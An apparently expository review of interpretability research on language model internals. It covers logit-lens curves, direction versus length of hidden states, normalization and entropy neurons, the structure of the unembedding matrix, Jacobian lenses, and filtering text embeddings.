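Haim and McNamee computed this correlation at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They took 1,000 Wikipedia passages that all end in a full stop, compared the final full stops with one another, and used a symmetric version of KL divergence to measure how far apart the final predictions were. They did the same for the fourth-to-last tokens, which vary from passage to passage.

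For the varying tokens, the angle between two states was unrelated to the divergence of their predictions in the early layers. The two became positively correlated only in roughly the last third of the layers. Straight-line distance, which also depends on the lengths of the vectors, had no stable relation to divergence at any depth. When the researchers shuffled the words of each passage, the relation between angle and divergence was no longer consistent. For the full stops, both angle and straight-line distance correlated positively with divergence, and the correlation grew gradually with depth.

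Like the full stops, homonyms are single tokens that appear in different contexts. If they behave the same way, late cosines should track differences between predictions better than middle-layer cosines do, even though the late distances are smaller on average. Some correlation near the end is unavoidable, because the unembedding computes the prediction from the last state and similar inputs tend to give similar outputs. The depth at which the correlation starts is more informative.

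### Changing direction without changing length

The same study tested which parts of a state control the answer, using 144 prompts of the form "Two months from May is". The models answered 95%, 85% and 70% of them correctly. An input edit moved the state at "May" towards "June" by adding the average state at "June" minus the average state at "May". An output edit changed the state at the last token by adding the average state from prompts the model answered "August" minus the average from those it answered "July".

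Input edits, whether to the starting month or the number of months, worked in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and output edits worked instead in the last third. Any decoder must show this change somewhere, so the finding is the depth at which it occurs.

Haim and McNamee then repeated both edits in two restricted forms. One replaced a state's direction with the average direction for the target but kept its length, and the other changed only the length. Direction edits to the last token worked in the last third of the layers, but those to input tokens failed at every layer. Length edits failed everywhere. They concluded that late layers encode the prediction in angles, and that angles in early layers are readable but do not control the prediction.

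The conclusion about early layers is too strong. Adding a vector to an input token worked there, and changing only its length did not, so the addition must have acted at least partly through direction. The direction edit is probably more disruptive than addition, because it overwrites everything specific to that token's state, whereas addition leaves most of it in place.

Other experiments also found that direction carries most of the information. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained linear probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes given only a state's direction did about as well as probes given the full state, while probes given only its length were near chance. But length still mattered when they pushed states strongly towards a concept at 75% depth.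 Making the altered states modestly longer reduced perplexity (how badly a model predicts text) by up to a factor of 1.8, with little change in the effect on the concept.

The length of an intermediate state can matter because later layers add to it, and the same addition turns a longer vector less. For example, adding (0, 5) turns (10, 0) by 27 degrees but turns (20, 0) by only 14.

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, changed either the direction or the length of Pythia-410M's middle-layer states, moving them an equal distance in each case. For small moves, changing direction increased the model's prediction loss 43 times as much as changing length, but for large moves the ratio fell to 1.4. On subject–verb agreement, changing length had the larger effect. A medium-sized change of length cut accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while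 an equally large change of direction left it at 87.9%. It is odd that accuracy barely fell in the second case, since the change of direction had nearly doubled the loss, from 4.1 to about 7.9. The agreement result needs replicating, particularly since Vardhan and Teja found different patterns in models with RMSNorm, the type of normalization that Llama and Qwen use.

### Does vector length act as a temperature?

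To explain why only direction steered the late layers, Haim and McNamee write the prediction as softmax(W_U h_L) and split the last state into its length and a unit vector ĥ_L for its direction:

softmax(‖h_L‖ · W_U ĥ_L)

In this formula, the vector's direction determines how the tokens rank by probability. Its length multiplies all the logits equally, so a longer vector gives a sharper distribution, as a lower temperature setting does.

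The formula leaves out the final normalization. RMSNorm computes

norm(h) = γ ⊙ h / √((1/d) Σ_i h_i² + ε)

where d is the number of dimensions, γ holds a learned scale for each dimension, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling h doubles both the numerator and, apart from ε, the denominator, so the logits stay the same. A change of length after the last layer therefore has practically no effect, and certainly not that of a temperature. The failed length edits don't support the temperature account either. Even if length did act as a temperature, multiplying all logits by a positive number could never make a different month the favourite.

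Models have a mechanism that resembles a temperature, but it works nearly in reverse. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) proposed it, and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested it. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the state's 768 directions have almost no effect on the output of the unembedding. Certain neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, write almost entirely into these directions, which makes the state longer but has almost no direct effect on the logits. Normalization then divides the whole state by a larger number, which shrinks the part that the unembedding reads and makes the prediction less certain.

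Stolfo and colleagues checked this by fixing each neuron's activation at its average value, once letting the normalization scale adjust and once holding it constant. For randomly chosen neurons, the two versions affected the loss about equally. For entropy neurons, the effect was much smaller when the scale was held constant. They found similar neurons in models as large as Llama 2 7B.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the last layer adds 10 to the first coordinate of both states, giving (20, 1) and (20, −1), and normalization then returns them to their earlier length of about 10, at roughly (10, 0.5) and (10, −0.5). Their cosine rises from 0.98 to 0.995, the probability of the favoured word falls from 0.9975 to 0.95, and the divergence between the two predictions falls from 6 nats to 2.7. A shared component that the unembedding does not use can therefore make late states look alike,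 but it also makes their predictions more alike. For predictions to diverge while the states converge, later layers must also move the difference between the senses into directions that the unembedding uses.

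## What does late commitment imply for the unembedding projection?

Logit-lens curves often stay flat for most of the network and jump in the last few layers, just before the unembedding turns the final hidden state into scores. The unembedding is a fixed matrix that multiplies every final state by the same numbers, so it cannot settle the answer. But the last layers have to produce a state that this matrix can decode, and that requirement alone can cause a late jump.

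### What a fixed matrix can do

The unembedding gives identical final states the same prediction, so it can predict different words for the flooded-river and vanished-money texts only if some layer has already separated them. It also leaves a state halfway between the two undecided. In the two-coordinate example from the previous section, the midpoint (10, 0) gives "muddy" and "closed" 50% each. If the software then draws "muddy", random sampling has made the choice, and the model can use the result only when it receives "muddy" as input.

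The normalization before the unembedding changes little. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes Γ for its learned gains and r for the state's root-mean-square size, so the whole final step is

logits = W_U Γ h_L / r(h_L)

Dividing every logit by the same positive r cannot reorder the tokens.

Within these limits, W_U determines which differences between states show up in the output, and how strongly. Only differences between its rows affect the probabilities, so let W̃ be W_U after subtracting the average row, and let h be the normalized state. The singular value decomposition splits the product into separate channels:

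W̃h = Σ_i σ_i (v_i · h) u_i

Each v_i is a direction in the hidden state, each u_i is a pattern of scores across the vocabulary, and all of them have length 1. The singular value σ_i is the strength of the channel from v_i to u_i. If σ_i is zero, v_i is a null direction, and changing the state along it doesn't affect the probabilities. A real W_U may have no exact null direction, but it can have directions with very small σ_i, like the dozen or so that entropy neurons write to in GPT-2 Small.

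With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, moving the state by 10 along a direction with σ_i = 100 changes a typical logit by 10 × 100/√100,000, or about 3.2, while the same move along a direction with σ_i = 1 changes it by about 0.03. Both moves count equally in a cosine between states.

A weak direction can still matter, because these figures are averages over the vocabulary. If the pattern u_i is concentrated on a single token, the move along the weak direction changes that token's logit by nearly 10.

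### Three explanations of a late jump

Suppose the logit lens shows almost no preference between "muddy" and "closed" at layer 25 of 32 and a strong one for "muddy" at layer 30. Let x be the part of the state that separates the two words' logits, measured as the resulting logit difference, and y a part that W_U ignores. At least three histories fit the curve:

| Explanation | (x, y) at layer 25 | (x, y) at layer 30 |
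|---|---|---|
| Late computation | (0, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Change of coordinates | (0, 4) | (4, 0) |
| Amplification | (0.2, 0) | (4, 0) |

In the amplification case, x has to grow faster than the rest of the state, because normalization cancels any growth that all dimensions share.

The logit lens can reveal amplification if one plots logit differences. A difference of 0.2 gives "muddy" a 55% probability against "closed". That is easy to overlook on a probability plot beside the later 98%, but the difference would have the right sign across many texts. Late computation and a change of coordinates both give a logit difference of zero at layer 25, so the logit lens cannot be used to distinguish them.

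A probe trained at layer 25 should succeed if the preference is already there in other coordinates and fail if the model computes it later. The same probe, applied unchanged at layer 30, should keep working if later layers amplify the preference and stop working if they change its coordinates. It may still work after a change of coordinates if later layers copied the content into x and left the original in y. Such leftover copies are likely, because additions to the residual stream persist by default.

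Patching tests whether the model uses what the probe found. If later layers convert y into x, copying only the y component from the river run into the money run at layer 25 should move the answer towards "muddy". Under late computation, there is no y component at layer 25 to copy.

Successful probes and patches leave some doubt about whether a layer already holds the answer, because both can work with information from which the answer could be computed. A probe for "21" might combine separate traces of 17 and 4, and a patch might carry those traces to later layers that add them. Comparing 17 + 4 with 17 − 4 helps, because the operands are the same but the answers differ. If a direction encodes the answer, the activation along it should change with the answer.

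### Which explanation fits the evidence?

The best evidence for a change of coordinates comes from Lombardo and colleagues. In the middle phase of their eight models, the trained lens ranked the final token first at up to about 56% of positions, while the logit lens did so at 3% to 10%. In the last phase, the logit lens rose to between 30% and 50%. At close to half of all positions, a linear map could recover the prediction well before W_U could. In some of these cases, the trained lens may have inferred the prediction from its ingredients. At the remaining positions, the trained lens ranked a different token first, so late computation is still possible there.

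The same study has some evidence of amplification, since the updates that layers add to the residual stream grew by up to ten times in the last phase. This isn't conclusive, because the state also gets longer. The updates were nearly perpendicular to the state at every depth, which doesn't count against amplification. For example, adding (0, 3.6) to the state (10, 0.4) multiplies the second coordinate by ten, although the cosine between the update and the state is 0.04. Lombardo and colleagues did no patching and describe their evidence as correlational.

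For ambiguous words, the patching results of Scott and colleagues are evidence against late computation, since the word's state in the middle layers already largely determined the next prediction. In Opus 4.5's three-step calculation, however, the final result appeared only in the last layers, after the intermediate values, so the model probably computed it late. There is therefore no reason to expect every late jump to have the same explanation.

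The Jacobian lens might seem the ideal instrument here, since *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents it as a correction for changes of coordinates between layers. However, a pure change of coordinates would leave lengths alone, and the average Jacobian J does not. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that for a direction v of length 1

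‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The factor a is the average size of the final layer's response to a small push along v. The other two factors, which lie between 0 and 1, measure how well the responses agree across later token positions (ρ_τ) and across contexts (ρ_c). Suppose two concepts are equally strong at layer 15, and later layers enlarge one eightfold and halve the other. If the two agreement factors are the same for both, the first concept's transported vector is 16 times longer. A high score in the Jacobian lens can therefore reflect amplification by later layers.

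Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on four open models using held-out text, and the lens's leading directions scored higher than random ones on all three factors. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) gives a more favourable account, in which the average Jacobian approximates the best linear readout, with errors where later layers are nonlinear or hidden states aren't normally distributed. Ostrow and colleagues distrust that kind of derivation because transformer states contain extreme values. Under either account, the lens does not distinguish a change of coordinates from amplification.

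Another measurement in Sonnet 4.5 suggests that much of the amplification happens before the final layers. In the middle band, the next MLP's output for a Jacobian-lens direction was up to about ten times as large as for a random direction. The ratio was near 1 before that band and fell again in the final layers. But this measures the size of the MLP's output, not whether it points in the same direction as the input. The lens also favours directions with large effects on later layers, so a high ratio is partly to be expected.

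### What does W_U contain?

The rows of W_U are arranged partly by meaning, so a final state that gives one word a high score tends to raise the scores of related words too. The most detailed map of this kind, by Kozlowski and colleagues, is of the input embeddings, so it covers W_U only in models that tie the two, meaning they use one matrix for both. Gemma 3 does this, but the larger Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models don't.

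Kozlowski and colleagues built each of their 28 axes, such as kind–cruel, by averaging the differences between ten pairs of antonyms. The axes overlap considerably. Three dimensions captured 40% to 55% of the variation in words' positions on the axes, compared with about 11% if the axes had been unrelated. The main dimension ran from bad to good, as it does in human ratings. Whitening the matrix, which removes much of the overlap, lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%, so at least part of the overlap reflects meaning.

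Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, studied models with separate input and output embedding matrices, using 153 training checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B. The match between word vectors and human similarity ratings had nearly reached its final level by about 15% of training, and the output embeddings behaved much like the input embeddings. Yet the two matrices were only weakly correlated. The correlation peaked at around the same 15% and then declined, and it was higher for frequent words than for rare ones.

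The vectors kept changing after that. Rare technical nouns moved closer to their plurals, and words of similar frequency rank gradually moved closer together throughout training. The vocabulary is thus arranged by frequency as well as meaning, and frequency becomes more prominent as training goes on.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study a separate question, whether a layer's content lines up with W_U. These networks learn to rebuild a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Liu and Deng passed every feature through the final normalization and W_U and looked at the tokens that scored highest. They counted a feature as coherent if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its scores were concentrated on few tokens.

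In Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate input embedding and unembedding matrices, the share of coherent features rose from near zero in the first layers to over 50% at the last. In two Gemma-2 models, which tie the two matrices, the share was high in the first and last layers and low in the middle, averaging 24% and 26%. Tying explains the early peak, because a feature that identifies the current token projects back onto that token when the input embeddings are also the rows of W_U. In Llama, such features appeared only when projected onto the input embedding matrix, where the coherent share was high at first and negligible after the first third of the network.

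The percentages depend on where Liu and Deng set their thresholds, which they calibrated so that half the features at two thirds of the depth passed each criterion. The shape of the curves is more trustworthy because it hardly changed when they moved the thresholds. When they removed coherent features from running models, the logit of the feature's top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for matched features that were not coherent.

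Llama's rise fits all three explanations of a late jump. Each layer has its own dictionary, so the analysis cannot show whether a coherent feature in the last layer was already present in an earlier layer in different coordinates.

### Frequent tokens in text embeddings

The arrangement by frequency causes problems for software that uses final states to compare texts. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applied W_U to embeddings of whole texts and found that the highest-ranked tokens were mostly common ones with little meaning. For Llama 3.1 8B's embedding of a passage about the logit lens, the top tokens were "the", a comma and "a".

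To find where these tokens come from, they constructed the final state that would predict every token at its average frequency. They then removed one singular direction of W_U at a time and measured how much the logits of the 100 most frequent tokens changed. Removing the strongest and the weakest directions changed these logits the most. The logits of infrequent and randomly chosen tokens changed much less.

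The weakest directions are surprisingly important here, given how little they usually affect the logits, but this is partly a result of the method. The method constructs the average state by inverting W_U on the log token frequencies, which divides each component by σ_i. Projecting the state forwards multiplies each component by σ_i again, so the singular values cancel. The test therefore shows which vocabulary patterns u_i resemble token frequency, but not how much a real state uses them.

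Their correction, EmbedFilter, keeps only the middle of the spectrum. If V_mid holds the directions to keep, one per column, an embedding e becomes

ẽ = V_mid V_midᵀ e

After filtering, the same Llama embedding ranked "activations" and "representations" near the top, along with a few stray word fragments. Storing only the coordinates V_midᵀ e saves space and leaves the distances between filtered embeddings unchanged. (The paper's appendix goes on to equate these with the original distances. That must be a mistake, since a filter that preserved the original distances could not improve anything.)

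The test covered 49 datasets from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, three models and two prompting methods. Removing half the dimensions raised the average score in all six combinations of model and prompt, by 3% to 14%. Even with an eighth of the dimensions left, every score stayed above its unfiltered baseline. The 14% gain was for the combination with the lowest baseline score, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a repeated-text prompt.

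With the one-word prompt, the same Qwen model served to compare different filters. Each removed half of the directions:

| Directions removed | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.07 |
| Strongest and weakest (EmbedFilter) | 54.57 |
| Weakest | 53.19 |
| Strongest | 47.53 |
| Middle | 47.13 |

Removing the weakest half of the directions alone gave about 70% of the improvement, and removing the strongest half did harm. Wu and colleagues attribute this to weak directions being more likely to encode frequent tokens. Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation, which is that cosine similarity gives full weight to a large component in a weak direction even though the prediction hardly depends on it. Anything the model stores there therefore distorts the comparison, whether or not it relates to frequency. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

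Whitening the embeddings, which requires a sample of other texts, reached 53.04. The paper does not compare against plain centering, the natural test of whether a shared average component causes the problem. The results do show that an unfiltered final state understates how well the last layer can represent a text.

### Choosing a layer for embeddings

Training favors arranging the last layers' states by the next token instead of by meaning, because only the parts of a state that lie along W_U's directions affect the output. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) shows the effect in small transformers trained on artificial languages. In one language, each input named a shade of red or blue and a variety of one of four shapes, and the model had to output one of eight labels, such as "red circle". The labels did not indicate that a red circle has more in common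 with a red square than with a blue star.

Early in training, the last-layer states nevertheless reflected shared colours and shapes. With more training, especially in the larger models, this structure weakened and the states moved towards an arrangement that depended only on the label. This arrangement was generally strongest near the output, while similarity of meaning could stay visible in earlier and middle layers. Training for 10,000 passes over 800 examples is extreme, and real text rarely gives such clean labels, so the experiment shows the direction in which training pushes the states but not how far it pushes them in a large model.

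This supports testing intermediate layers first when the goal is to compare meanings. Where only final states are available, a filter derived from W_U takes little compute and is worth trying. Applying the same filter to a middle layer without testing it would be risky, because the directions it removes are defined in the last layer's coordinates. The gains from filtering and from choosing an earlier layer may also overlap. Wu and colleagues tested only final-layer embeddings, so they did not measure this overlap.

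Scott and colleagues suggest using the model's predictions as well as its embeddings, because predictions may retain distinctions that cosine similarity misses. This could help with ambiguous words, but it would work less well for whole texts, because two unrelated sentences can have the same most likely next token, such as a full stop.

### Reading lens curves and choosing where to intervene

A jump in a logit-lens curve shows the layer at which W_U can decode the content, but the model may have computed it earlier. Running a trained lens or probe on the same texts can show whether the content was already recoverable before that layer. The interpretation of early-layer readings also depends on whether the model ties its embedding and unembedding matrices. In tied models, the logit lens may return the current token, as it often did in BLOOM and OPT 125M.

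The same distinction matters for anyone who wants to change the output. After the last layer, the rows of W_U give the exact direction. To make token b overtake token a, the smallest sufficient change to the normalized state points along w_b − w_a and has length

(logit_a − logit_b) / ‖w_b − w_a‖

With a gap of 3 logits and rows 1.5 apart, the length is 2. The change affects only the next word at that position, because no layers remain to carry it further.

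Adding w_b − w_a in the middle of the network would ignore the remaining layers, as the logit lens does, so a direction measured at the layer itself is a better choice. One option is to map the token's unembedding row back through the average Jacobian, as *U-Space* (2026) does, which gives J_ℓᵀ Γ w_b when the normalization's gains are included. This direction includes the effect of later amplification, which helps to predict how large the response will be. To change an interpretation, the edit also has to come before the layers that use it, even if the logit lens shows the result clearly in later layers.

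Edits along one direction of meaning have side effects on others, which the angles between the directions partly predict. When Kozlowski and colleagues moved the input vector for "winter" towards "beautiful", Gemma 3 also rated winter as kinder. Across pairs of axes, these side effects grew with the cosine between the axes, reaching about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model. At the output, adding a vector d to the normalized final state changes the logit of every token t by w_t · d. In a model with tied matrices, pushing the state towards "beautiful" will therefore also tend to raise the logits of words for kindness.
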